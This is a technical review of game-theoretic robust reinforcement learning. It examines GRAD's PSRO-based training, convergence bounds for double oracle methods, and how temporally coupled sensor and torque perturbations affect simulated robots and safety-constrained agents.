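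The PSRO procedure that Liang and colleagues build on stops when the estimate of what players could gain by changing strategy is zero or less. This does not prove that the players have reached an equilibrium. Imperfect best responses give only a lower bound on the possible gain, as Bighashdel and colleagues explain, so a better-trained opponent might still find a weakness. Researchers can also stop after a fixed amount of training. GRAD's experiments used 10 million steps for Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, and 20 million for Ant and Humanoid, a simulated human figure.

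### Networks, budgets and adversaries

Both players in GRAD learn with PPO and use the same kind of network. An input layer converts the readings into 64 numbers, a single LSTM layer with 64 units combines them with information from earlier steps, and an output layer produces the action. The agent therefore has memory, unlike the agent in the paper's formal definition.

The attack budget ε rises from zero to its full value over the first half of training, which gives the agent time to learn to walk. If the rise is steady, and the final budget is 0.05 with 10 million training steps, the budget is 0.025 after 2.5 million steps. The limit on how much a perturbation can change from one step to the next, ε̄, rises in the same way. Its final value is usually one fifth of ε, or one tenth for some of the simpler robots.

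A growing budget changes the game throughout the first half of training, so the adversaries that a population method stores in that period have learned to attack with less than the full budget. GRAD keeps these adversaries, whereas ATLA would overwrite them. Keeping them should do little harm, because the meta-Nash equilibrium gives no weight to an adversary against which the agent earns more than the value of the meta-game.

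GRAD uses a different kind of adversary for each kind of attack. For state attacks, it uses PA-AD, which combines a trained director with an actor that searches for the false reading. For action attacks, it uses a network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program adds to the agent's action. This network does not receive the action the agent has drawn, so randomness within an episode can help the agent, as it does in Tessler and colleagues' model with simultaneous choices.

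The mixed adversary attacks both readings and actions. A single director still chooses one direction, which one actor turns into a false reading and another into a change to the action. The director therefore has no more numbers to choose than in an ordinary PA-AD attack. It also cannot direct the two attacks independently, which may make the mixed adversary weaker than one whose director could.

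Liang and colleagues trained separate GRAD agents for state, action and mixed attacks, so each adversary population contains variations on one type of attack. They chose most of the training settings with a small search guided by earlier results for PPO and ATLA. Because training GRAD takes a lot of computation, they began that search on a much simpler task, an inverted pendulum.

### Using the finished mixture

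GRAD outputs σₐ, which gives a probability for each policy in the agent's population. To use it, a program draws one policy at the start of each episode and lets it control the robot until the episode ends. Averaging the networks, or the torques they choose, would not have the same effect. If one policy leans the robot north and another leans it south, a robot halfway between them stands upright, and the payoff matrix contains no information about how well that works.

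McMahan, Gordon and Blum could replace their mixture with a single policy that randomises at every step, because their adversary changes the cost of being in a place but not how the robot moves. A single randomising policy can therefore visit every place as often as the mixture does, so it has the same expected cost as the mixture wherever the sensors are placed. An adversary that falsifies readings or alters torques changes where the robot goes, so a single policy that matches the mixture against one such adversary may not match it against another.

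Using only the newest policy would be simpler. Lanctot and colleagues tested this in laser tag, a game in which two players score points by hitting each other with a light beam. They trained several pairs of players separately, then measured how much of the average reward was lost when players from different pairs met. The middle columns below show results for a parallel version of PSRO with ten levels of policies.

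| Map | Full mixture | Newest policy only | Ordinary independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small2 | 5.5% | 14.7% | 34.2% |
| Small3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 62.5% |
| Small4 | 15.0% | 11.8% | 71.7% |

The newest policy kept most of the benefit on all three maps. The full mixture did clearly better on two and slightly worse on the third. However, none of these opponents had trained to defeat the finished players, and a single fixed policy is most at risk from an attacker trained to defeat it.

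The wind game shows this risk. At the start of round 3, the robot's newest policy is "lean south", which a north wind always defeats. The even mixture of the two leans averages 5 in either wind, as long as the adversary doesn't know which lean the robot has drawn when it sets the wind. An adversary that sees the draw can send the opposite wind every time, and the robot then scores 0. If the adversary sees the draw in one episode out of five, the average falls to 4. Even when the draw stays secret, the robot scores 0 in half the episodes, because the mixture guarantees only an average. Bracing earns 7 even if the adversary knows the robot will do it.

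An adversary may also work out which policy was drawn by watching the robot's posture, since GRAD's adversaries see the true state at every step and their networks have memory. This doesn't undermine the equilibrium, because the game allows adversaries to watch the robot and the payoff matrix already reflects how well the stored adversaries exploit what they see. The guarantee fails when the attacker has information that the game doesn't allow, for example through access to the robot's random number generator.

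The mixture's guarantee also fails if the draw is not repeated. If a manufacturer picked one policy from the mixture for each robot and installed it permanently, an attacker could practise against that robot indefinitely, as it could against any single frozen policy. An attacker that trains against one member of the mixture can drive the return below the guaranteed level, so a fair robustness test of the equilibrium has to draw a new policy for every episode of the attacker's training.

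## Does the method converge, and how long can it take?

Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if the game is finite and every new policy is close enough to a best response. The proof puts no useful limit on the number of rounds, and their robot experiments don't meet its conditions.

### The convergence proof

The proposition covers MDPs with a fixed number of discrete actions and a finite horizon, meaning that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. In the proof, ε is an error tolerance measured in points of return and is unrelated to the attack budget. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy.

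Let σₐ and σᵥ be the current mixtures, and let π′ₐ and π′ᵥ be the policies that GRAD has just trained against them. The measured exploitability is

$$\hat e = J(\pi'_a,\sigma_v)-J(\sigma_a,\pi'_v).$$

The proof assumes that each new policy does at most ε/4 worse than an exact best response, and that GRAD stops once ê falls below ε/2. The true exploitability e then satisfies

$$e\;\le\;\hat e+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\;<\;\varepsilon.$$

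Neither player's possible gain can be negative, so if the two gains add up to less than ε, each is less than ε.

Suppose the tolerance is 400 points. The new agent policy averages 4,290 against the adversary's mixture, and the agent's mixture averages 4,100 against the new adversary. The difference, 190, is the measured exploitability, and GRAD stops because it is below the stopping threshold of 200. An exact best response could improve on each new policy by at most 100 points, so the agent could have reached at most 4,390, and the adversary could have held the agent's mixture to no less than 4,000. True exploitability is therefore at most 390.

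GRAD eventually stops if there are finitely many deterministic policies. Suppose that both new policies in some round were already in the populations. Because the meta-game is at equilibrium, the agent's policy can't earn more than the meta-game's value, and the adversary's policy can't push the agent's payoff below it. Measured exploitability is then zero or less, and GRAD stops. Every round that doesn't end the process must therefore add at least one missing policy, and there are only finitely many to add. In the worst case, the populations end up containing every deterministic policy, and the meta-game becomes the full game.

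The number of deterministic policies can be finite but still enormous. For example, if an agent with memory sees one of three readings at each of five steps and picks one of two actions each time, it can face 363 different histories of readings. It therefore has 2³⁶³ deterministic policies, or roughly 10¹⁰⁹.

### Why the proof doesn't cover the robots

The walker's torques and the adversary's perturbations are both continuous, and either alone makes the number of policies infinite. Discrete actions wouldn't be enough to make it finite, because a policy could switch actions at any angle of the torso's lean, so the proof also needs a finite number of possible readings. It counts only deterministic policies, whereas PPO trains policies that draw their actions at random. GRAD may still converge on the walker, but this proof is no reason to expect it to.

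The assumption about best responses is more worrying because nobody can check it. A weak adversary makes measured exploitability too low, possibly by a lot. The PPO walker withstood three attacks, but its score fell to 914 points under a fourth. With an adversary no better than the first three, its measured exploitability could have been close to zero when the true value was about 3,500.

*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) compared several learning algorithms as a source of best responses in simulated car racing. Two standard ones, SAC and TD3, appeared to converge when judged by exploitability. But the TD3 cars often drove in circles without getting anywhere, and the SAC cars frequently left the track. A learner that drives badly probably also makes a poor attacker, so the measured exploitability was probably low because neither player could exploit the other.

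Bighashdel and colleagues call the result of such a search a "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium", meaning that the search found no better response with the computing power available. They also give a milder condition for convergence. In a finite game, PSRO with meta-Nash weights eventually reaches an equilibrium as long as training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. PPO more plausibly meets this condition than the ε/4 condition, but the milder condition provides no rule for when to stop.

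GRAD's fixed-length training runs took about 20 hours on one V100 graphics processor for Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, and about 40 for Ant and Humanoid. Liang and colleagues say the number of rounds PSRO may need is a limitation when computing power is scarce.

### The bigger-number game

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the number of rounds the double oracle algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the size of the game, even with exact best responses.

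The first example is a version of matching pennies in which one player picks a string of k binary digits, one at a time, and the other tries to guess it. A player must use all 2^k strings to be completely unpredictable, so double oracle has to collect every one. But it finds an approximate solution quickly. After 2t rounds, each player has t strings and their strategies are within 1/t of equilibrium.

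In the bigger-number game, two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1 without seeing the other's choice. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. If the numbers are equal, neither player scores. At the only equilibrium, both players pick n − 1, which beats every other number.

Suppose both players start with 0. Against 0, the number 1 earns 2 points and anything larger earns only 1, so the best response is 1. Once both have 0 and 1, both play 1 at the meta-Nash equilibrium, and the best response is 2. With 16 numbers, double oracle proceeds as follows:

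| Round | Stored numbers | Both players choose | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0–1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0–2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 0–14 | 14 | 15 | 4 |
| 16 | 0–15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Exploitability stays at 4 until the last round, so a researcher watching it would see no sign of progress. Starting from random numbers doesn't help much. The larger of two random numbers is on average about 2n/3, and the highest stored number rises by at most one per round, so about n/3 rounds remain.

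So far the number of rounds is only proportional to the number of choices, but it can be exponential in the size of the game's description. Suppose each player announces the number as k binary digits, one per time step, without seeing the other's digits. There are now n = 2^k numbers, but scoring the game requires tracking only which player is ahead and whether the lead could still turn out to be exactly one. (If the first digits are 1 and 0, for example, 1000 beats 0111 by one, but any other endings give a bigger gap.) This takes at most five states per digit. With 20 digits, the game has about 100 states and 1,048,576 possible numbers. Double oracle started from 0 needs over a million rounds, even though the equilibrium policy is to announce the digit 1 at every step.

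This result doesn't depend on how ties are broken, because every round has exactly one best response. For games in which both players see the full state, Zhang and Sandholm needed a less natural assumption. In their example, the bigger number always wins 1 point, so every number above the opponent's is an equally good response, and double oracle is slow only if it keeps picking the smallest of them. A random pick would cover about half the remaining distance to the largest number on average.

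The result for hidden information is the relevant one for state attacks, where the agent can't see the true state. Finding a near-optimal defence against false observations is NP-hard, so some very slow cases were to be expected. But nobody has shown that the game a walking robot faces resembles the bigger-number game, in which each improvement makes only the next small improvement worthwhile. Zhang and Sandholm themselves say that double oracle tends to converge very fast in practice, and that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play even in games far too large to enumerate. They cite versions of PSRO that play StarCraft and Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

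Even 100 rounds is a lot, because each round trains two neural networks. If 100 rounds shared GRAD's 10 million steps equally, each new policy would get 50,000 steps, or about 50 full-length walks. That is very little training for learning to walk, let alone for coming within ε/4 of a best response.

### Stopping early

Researchers usually stop PSRO before it converges, so the quality of the intermediate mixtures matters. These mixtures don't improve in the bigger-number game, and in other games they get worse. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. The table shows the row player's winnings.

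| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **Row plays C** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If both players start with only A, each could gain 1 by switching to B, so exploitability is 2. Double oracle adds B. In the meta-game B beats A, so both players always choose B. Each could then gain 2 by switching to C, so exploitability doubles to 4. Adding C in the next round brings it to 0, but stopping after the second round would leave both players with a more exploitable policy than the original.

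Anytime double oracle corrects the mistake of considering only opponents already in the population. It picks the mixture of stored policies with the best worst-case result against all opponents in the full game. With A and B in the population, this means playing A two thirds of the time and B one third. Each player can lose at most 2/3, so total exploitability is 4/3. Exploitability cannot rise from one round to the next, because every old mixture is still available after the population grows.

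It isn't feasible to search every possible opponent when the policies are neural networks. Anytime PSRO approximates the search by continuously training one opponent while shifting the mixture's weights towards policies that do well against it. This loses the exact guarantee, though exploitability rarely rose in the experiments. The most relevant test for robots was a simple game with continuous actions and PPO as the learner. Ordinary PSRO's exploitability rose repeatedly in this game, and for roughly the first five million episodes it was higher than at PSRO's random starting point. Anytime PSRO stayed below that starting level throughout. However, McAleer and colleagues chose this game because PSRO was known to do badly on it. On a small poker game with neural networks, the two methods were about equally exploitable by the end.

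A user of GRAD might get some of this benefit without changing how the populations grow. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that the exploitability of the best available mixture never rises under any version of PSRO, for the same reason as above. The user could therefore run PSRO as usual and search for the least exploitable mixture only at the end.

### Getting more from each round

Extensive-form double oracle, published in 2021, lets a player switch between stored policies at every decision instead of following one for the whole episode. Two policies that differ at 20 decision points can then be combined in up to 2²⁰ ways. Zhang and Sandholm note that the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the size of the game tree, which has a separate branch for every possible history. But that tree has about a trillion endings for the 20-digit bigger-number game, and it would be infinite for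 a robot with continuous readings.

*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) builds on anytime PSRO and adds a second new policy per round, trained against the opponent's newest one. It also allows policies that randomise within an episode, so in the string-guessing game a single policy that flips a coin for each digit could replace all 2^k fixed strings. Bighashdel and colleagues report that the second policy improved results in experiments.

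Other researchers have cut the time each round takes. Pipeline PSRO trains several policies at once, each against the policies at the levels below it, so that later policies are already partly trained when their turn comes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, also avoid filling in the payoff matrix by adjusting the opponent's mixture while the new policy trains against it. On two toy poker games, they reported cutting running time 50-fold and data tenfold, with similar exploitability. With 100 policies per player, the payoff matrix would have 10,000 entries, so the saving grows with the population.

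In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examine which policies are worth adding. They consider rules that choose the training mixture from the stored payoffs alone, such as meta-Nash weights, equal weights or a minimum probability for each policy. They prove that for every such rule, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy first. For some of these games, a rule that uses the full game's payoffs would finish in S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of policies in the equilibrium.

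Global PSRO tries to get some of that knowledge by experiment. In each round it trains candidate responses to several mixtures, one chosen in the usual way and the rest at random. It then estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be after adding each candidate. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate. One network plays all the candidates, which reduces the computation needed.

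The largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid secretly for prizes. The figures below are the estimated exploitability of the best mixture in each population, averaged over four runs. Every method had the same total number of steps.

| Method | 19 million steps | 77 million | 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, meta-Nash weights | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
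| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Global PSRO has a large lead, and much of it seems to come from the selection step, since picking a candidate at random gave far worse results in smaller games. On Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, ordinary PSRO did as well or slightly better. Anytime PSRO had lost its early advantage by the end, but this measure scores the best mixture available, so it does not reflect the benefit of choosing a better mixture, which is the main point of the anytime method.

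None of these rules for choosing mixtures would make double oracle finish sooner in the bigger-number game. Against any mixture of stored numbers, a number more than one above the highest in use earns exactly 1 point, while the number just above the highest earns more, so the best response is never more than one step up. Anytime double oracle would at least lower exploitability gradually, from 4 towards 2, but it would still climb one number at a time.

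### Solvers without a double oracle

Fictitious play, which uses equal weights, has the same difficulty with that game. Its speed in general is even less certain than that of double oracle, which never needs more rounds than there are policies. In 2024, Zhang and Sandholm called finding a comparable polynomial bound for fictitious play one of the oldest open problems in game theory.

*DiffFP*, the racing study, uses fictitious play with continuous actions. Its policies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Such a policy can commit to passing on either the left or the right, whereas a Gaussian policy has to centre on one action and may end up in the middle. Starting behind an opponent, DiffFP's policy closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 3 of 20 for a rival diffusion-based method. Karthikeyan and Pant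 also ran all their main baselines inside fictitious play, so the results are stronger evidence about the policies than about fictitious play as an alternative to PSRO.

A more direct challenge to population methods comes from regularised policy gradients. These go back to training just two current policies against each other, and add terms that discourage cycling. One example, magnetic mirror descent, updates a policy by

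$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)\;-\;\alpha\,D(\pi\,\|\,\rho)\;-\;\frac{D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})}{\eta}\Big\},$$

where q(a) is the value of action a, D measures how far apart two policies are, and α and η set the strength of the last two terms. The first term favours actions that pay well. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, usually one that acts at random, and the third keeps each update small. In matching pennies, players without the second term can chase each other around the equilibrium indefinitely, while the pull towards random play draws them in. PPO has rough equivalents of all three terms, though researchers usually set its preference for randomness quite low.

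Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that PPO had done badly in such games mainly because its settings were poorly chosen. They tested seven algorithms on liar's dice and on versions of noughts and crosses and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small enough to compute exploitability exactly, so the results didn't depend on the strength of a trained attacker. Across 7,000 training runs, magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a close relative of PPO did best. PSRO did poorly in three of the five games and succeeded only occasionally in a fourth. Neural fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play for neural networks, came closer but usually fell short. In *BluffJAX* (2026), two versions of neural fictitious self-play typically failed to break even, despite training on twice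 as many samples as a baseline that combines learning with search.

This casts doubt on GRAD's case for storing a population, which rests on the failures of training against a single opponent. But Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO and none of its dozens of variants. Four of their five games are much alike, and all have discrete actions. They also stopped each run at 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm was still improving at that point. It is unknown whether the ranking would hold for a robot under attack. One useful test would be to add the same regularisation to ATLA, which already trains a single pair of policies.

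Liang and colleagues present GRAD's main idea as treating robust training as a zero-sum game. They describe PSRO as one way to solve that game and suggest that other game-theoretic algorithms might be more efficient. A regularised method would also have a practical advantage, since it produces a single policy and the defender would not have to hide from the attacker which policy had been drawn. However, all of GRAD's published results come from the version that uses PSRO.

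## What changes when perturbations are linked across time?

Liang and colleagues designed GRAD for disturbances that persist over time, such as wind. A standard adversary can push the walker hard forwards at one time step and hard backwards at the next, 0.008 seconds later, but real wind doesn't reverse that quickly. A temporally coupled adversary has to change its push gradually.

### Two limits instead of one

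Let $p_t$ be the perturbation at step t. In a state attack it is the false reading minus the true state, and in an action attack it is what the adversary adds to the agent's torques. A temporally-coupled adversary must obey two limits at every step:

$$\|p_t\|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\varepsilon.$$

The first constraint is the ordinary attack budget. The second limits how fast the perturbation changes, but not how fast the agent's readings change. If the true lean of the torso jumps, the reported lean may jump with it.

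Suppose ε = 0.1 and ε̄ = 0.02, and the adversary is adding 0.1 to one torque. At the next step it must add between 0.08 and 0.1. Reversing the push to −0.1 is a change of 0.2, so it takes ten steps. Under the ℓ∞ norm the limit applies to each torque separately, so the adversary can reverse all six in the same ten steps. A reversal takes ten steps for any budget at GRAD's usual setting, where ε̄ is one fifth of ε. Ten steps last 0.08 seconds on the walker, so this adversary can still reverse its push about twelve times a second, far faster than most changes in weather or sensor drift.

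If ε̄ is zero, the adversary chooses one perturbation at the start and keeps it for the whole episode, like a badly calibrated sensor or the steady winds in the wind game. A large enough ε̄ gives back the standard attack. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\|p_{t+1}\|+\|p_t\|\le 2\varepsilon,$$

so two perturbations within the budget never differ by more than 2ε. Any ε̄ of 2ε or more therefore rules nothing out. In the example the threshold is 0.2, ten times the chosen ε̄.

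### What each player gains from memory

A standard adversary attacking a frozen, memoryless agent needs only the true state to choose its perturbation. A coupled adversary also needs its last perturbation, because that limits what it can do next. Suppose a forward push does a walking agent a little harm now, but a backward push will do great harm when its right foot lands in ten time steps. A standard adversary can push forward until the last moment and then switch. A coupled adversary has to start shifting towards a backward push now, so it gives up most of the harm it could have done before the foot lands.

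For a state attack, the equation for the strongest attack on a frozen agent becomes

$$\tilde V(s,p)=\min_{p'}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s+p')\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s',p')\big],$$

where p is the last perturbation and the new one, p′, must satisfy both limits. On the walker, the adversary's problem now depends on 34 numbers instead of 17. In the pseudocode for GRAD's adversaries, the network receives only the current true state, so its LSTM layer has to supply the memory.

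The agent can benefit from memory too. In an action attack, it knows which torques it chose and sees how the robot moved, so in a simulator without randomness it could work out what the adversary added. If the adversary last added 0.08 to a torque, it will next add between 0.06 and 0.1, so the agent can subtract 0.08 in advance and reduce the error to at most 0.02. If the agent did this perfectly and its torques were not already at their limits, it would in effect face a budget of ε̄ instead of ε. This correction is useless against a standard adversary, whose next perturbation can be anywhere in the ball. It is also much harder under a state attack, because the agent never sees a true reading to compare with the false one.

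### Why classical planning assumes independence

In the older theory of robust MDPs, the agent sees the true state and the adversary chooses the physics from a set of possibilities. Most planning methods for this problem require the set to be rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an equivalent test. The set is rectangular if using any permitted version of the physics in some states and any other in the rest is always permitted as well.

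Real uncertainty is often linked across time. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum whose mass and rod length are unknown. A rectangular model lets the adversary pick a heavy pendulum at one step and a light one at the next. An agent that plans for such changes, which may never happen, behaves too cautiously.

A simplified version of one of Grand-Clément's examples shows the size of the error. A robot starts at the west end of a platform and earns one point for each step at which it stays in place. An eastward wind moves it to the east end, or keeps it there if it has already arrived, and a westward wind does the same for the west end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 10 under a permanent westward wind and 9 under a permanent eastward wind, because the robot misses only the first point.

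A planner that treats each state separately assumes the worst wind in each one, which blows east at the west end and west at the east end. It therefore predicts that the robot will shuttle back and forth forever and earn nothing. This is correct if the wind can reverse at every step. If the wind is steady, the robot earns 9 in the worst case, and if the wind can reverse only once every ten steps, the robot earns about 8.5.

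The planner miscalculates the worst case because it combines choices that the adversary cannot make together. In a rectangular set, the adversary can make the worst choice for every state at once, so the state-by-state calculation is exact. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. In Grand-Clément's proof, the agent earns reward only at its starting point, so the adversary lowers the return by making every round trip as long as possible. The worst return reaches a certain value only if some route visits every point exactly once before coming back, and deciding whether a network has such a route is NP-hard.

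Temporal coupling breaks independence more mildly, because the adversary's options at each step depend on its previous perturbation but on nothing earlier. Adding that perturbation to the state, as in the equation above, makes the options depend only on the current state, so step-by-step planning works again. But the agent can use such a plan only if it knows the previous perturbation.

Coupling also changes what makes a good defence. Grand-Clément shows that when the adversary can choose the physics afresh at each step, after seeing the state, an agent that also sees the state gains nothing by learning from the past. When the physics are unknown but fixed, learning can be enough by itself. For agents judged by their long-run average reward, *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) shows how to turn any learning algorithm with sublinear regret into an optimal robust policy. Sublinear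 regret means that the algorithm's average loss per step, compared with the best policy for the actual physics, shrinks towards zero. A temporally-coupled adversary lies between these two cases.

### Limiting how often, or how fast, the physics change

Researchers had studied linked disturbances long before GRAD. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) lets transition probabilities and rewards depart from their expected values in at most D states. If departures are rare and independent, many are unlikely to happen at once. For example, if each of 100 states has a 5% chance of departing, the paper's formula gives at least a 95% chance that no more than 11 do. A planner that allows for 11 departures is less pessimistic than one that assumes all 100 states go wrong together.

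The difficulty of planning depends on when the adversary chooses its departures. If it fixes them in advance and the agent cannot see them, finding the best policy is NP-hard, though it becomes tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. In the other version, the adversary decides as the episode unfolds, making at most D departures in total, and the agent learns of each one afterwards. Mannor and colleagues solve this by including the number of remaining departures in the state and planning backwards from the last step. With 100 states and D = 3, the planner considers 400 combinations of state and remaining departures at each step.

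The agent therefore has to recognise a departure when it happens. That is reasonable for a helicopter pilot who meets a storm, one of the paper's examples, but less so for a slightly wrong torque. Limiting the number of departures also rules out different attacks from those GRAD's limit rules out. An adversary allowed three departures can make three violent and unrelated changes, while a temporally-coupled adversary can interfere at every step but only gradually.

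Like GRAD, Zouitine and colleagues limit how fast perturbations can change, but they apply the limit to physical parameters such as mass and friction. The parameter vector can move by at most L per step. They prove that repeatedly applying the planning equation converges when the current parameters are added to the state. If the agent can't observe the parameters, that guarantee no longer holds, and a policy based on the current state alone may not be optimal.

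Zouitine and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on five simulated robots. One saw the current parameters, one saw the previous state and action (from which it might infer the parameters), and one saw only the current state. All three built on M2TD3, which trains an agent against the most damaging parameters it can find. With each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, L was 0.001, so crossing the whole range took 1,000 steps, compared with ten for GRAD. The table shows each finished agent's return against a new adversary trained against it under the same limit. Returns are scaled so that an undefended agent scores 0 and ordinary M2TD3 scores 1.

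| Training | Agent also sees | Five robots | Without Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 | Current parameters | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| Domain randomisation | Nothing | 1.47 | 1.62 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3 | Nothing | 2.90 | 2.62 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3 | Previous state and action | 2.10 | 2.98 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3 | Current parameters | 3.07 | 3.41 |

Training against slow changes clearly helped when the changes were slow. Even domain randomisation, which has no adversary, did better than M2TD3, so preparing for sudden jumps seems to have hurt performance. Over all five robots, the agent that saw the previous step did worse than the one that saw nothing extra, but this gap comes entirely from Humanoid, where scores varied widely between runs. On the other four robots, agents with more information scored higher, as the theory suggests.

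The advantage did not hold in every test. Zouitine and colleagues also kept the parameters fixed for whole episodes and took the worst result from 1,000 parameter combinations. In this test, the time-constrained agent with no extra information scored 1.02, level with M2TD3, and the one that observed the parameters scored only 0.39.

### Can a coupled attack do more damage?

Liang and colleagues argue that coupling can make an attack stronger. A robot that someone keeps pushing in one direction may find it harder to stay upright than one pushed alternately forwards and backwards. However, a standard adversary can also push steadily in one direction. Every coupled attack obeys the ordinary budget and is therefore a standard attack too, so for any agent π,

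$$\min_{\nu\,\text{standard}}J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\min_{\nu\,\text{coupled}}J(\pi,\nu).$$

The best coupled attack cannot do more damage than the best standard one. If a trained coupled attacker does more damage than a trained standard one, the standard attacker has not found its best attack.

Suppose the best possible standard attack would reduce a walker's return to 2,000, and the best possible coupled attack would reduce it to 2,300. Training might produce a standard attacker that reduces the return only to 2,900 and a coupled one that reduces it to 2,500. The coupled attack would then look 400 points stronger, although the best possible coupled attack is 300 points weaker than the best possible standard one.

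Liang and colleagues answer that a smaller search space makes good attacks easier to find, as long as it contains some, which is plausible. If an adversary perturbs a single torque in multiples of 0.02, between −0.1 and 0.1, a standard attack can follow about 26 billion sequences over ten steps. With ε̄ = 0.02, fewer than 220,000 remain.

The coupled attacker probably also explores better. Early in training, an attacker's choices are close to random, and independent random pushes mostly cancel out. A coupled attacker that has reached +0.1 cannot push the other way for at least six steps, so even its random attempts include sustained pushes, and it can learn how much harm they do. Liang and colleagues chose ε̄ partly by looking at how well their adversaries trained, so ε̄ serves as a training aid as well as a model of real disturbances.

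This explains how a coupled attack can outperform a standard one in a comparison. It also means that if a coupled attack reduces an agent's return to 2,500, the agent's robust return under standard attacks is at most 2,500, whatever the standard attacker achieved. A fair figure for standard robustness would be the lower of the two results.

Liang and colleagues also suggest that earlier defences can fail under coupled attacks because they become too conservative. But excessive caution can't explain a return below the level that an agent was supposed to guarantee. An agent that secured 3,000 against every standard attack would secure at least 3,000 against every coupled one. It might have earned more, say 3,500, by preparing only for gradual changes. If its return falls to 2,500, it was less robust to standard attacks than it seemed.

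### Coupled attacks on safety limits

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. For example, a simulated ball or car might earn reward for speed and incur a cost for crossing a boundary. An adversary that falsifies the agent's readings can try to lower the reward, raise the cost, or both.

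TCRL's definition of coupling differs from GRAD's. The limit on change is no longer fixed, but grows with every perturbation:

$$\bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|,\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

Xu and colleagues want to model attacks that build up, such as a roadside laser that slowly brightens until its glare registers as lane markings in a car's camera. But a fixed limit ε̄ on the change between steps already allows a gradual build-up. A growing limit lets the adversary make increasingly abrupt changes, until the coupling disappears. Suppose ε = 0.1, the starting limit is 0.02 and, for illustration, α = 0.1. If the adversary perturbs at full strength, its limit rises by 0.01 per step. After 18 steps the limit reaches 0.2, which is 2ε, and the adversary is a standard one from then on.

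The defence trains no attacker. It adapts the method of WocaR, the worst-case-aware defence from 2022, to costs instead of rewards. An extra critic estimates the highest cost that false readings could cause:

$$\underline Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}\underline Q_c(s',a')\Big],$$

where Ω(s′) contains every action that some reading within ε of s′ could provoke. Neither the last perturbation nor ε̄ appears in this equation. The critic therefore estimates the worst cost under standard attacks, which is also an upper limit for coupled ones. The paper's formula for training the critic has a minimum where this definition has a maximum. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the critic learned the cost under the most favourable false readings, which would defeat its purpose.

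TCRL also discourages rewards that are strongly correlated over time and limits how quickly the spread of recent rewards can change. Xu and colleagues reason that an attacker uses past rewards to predict how to do more harm. These measures would not stop an attacker that has the agent's own critics, as the coupled attacker in their tests did.

The table compares the average safety costs of TCRL, an undefended agent, and an agent trained against a "max-cost" attacker, a standard attack that looks for the false reading with the highest expected cost. Lower costs are better.

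| Task | Undefended, coupled attack | Max-cost training, coupled attack | TCRL, coupled attack | Max-cost training, max-cost attack | TCRL, max-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| Ball-Run | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| Car-Circle | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| Car-Run | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the coupled attack on all four tasks, by a wide margin for the ball and a small one for the car. The paper's headline cost reduction of up to 190.77 times comes from comparing TCRL on Car-Run with an agent trained only on random noise. Max-cost training already had a small cost on that task, and TCRL halved it.

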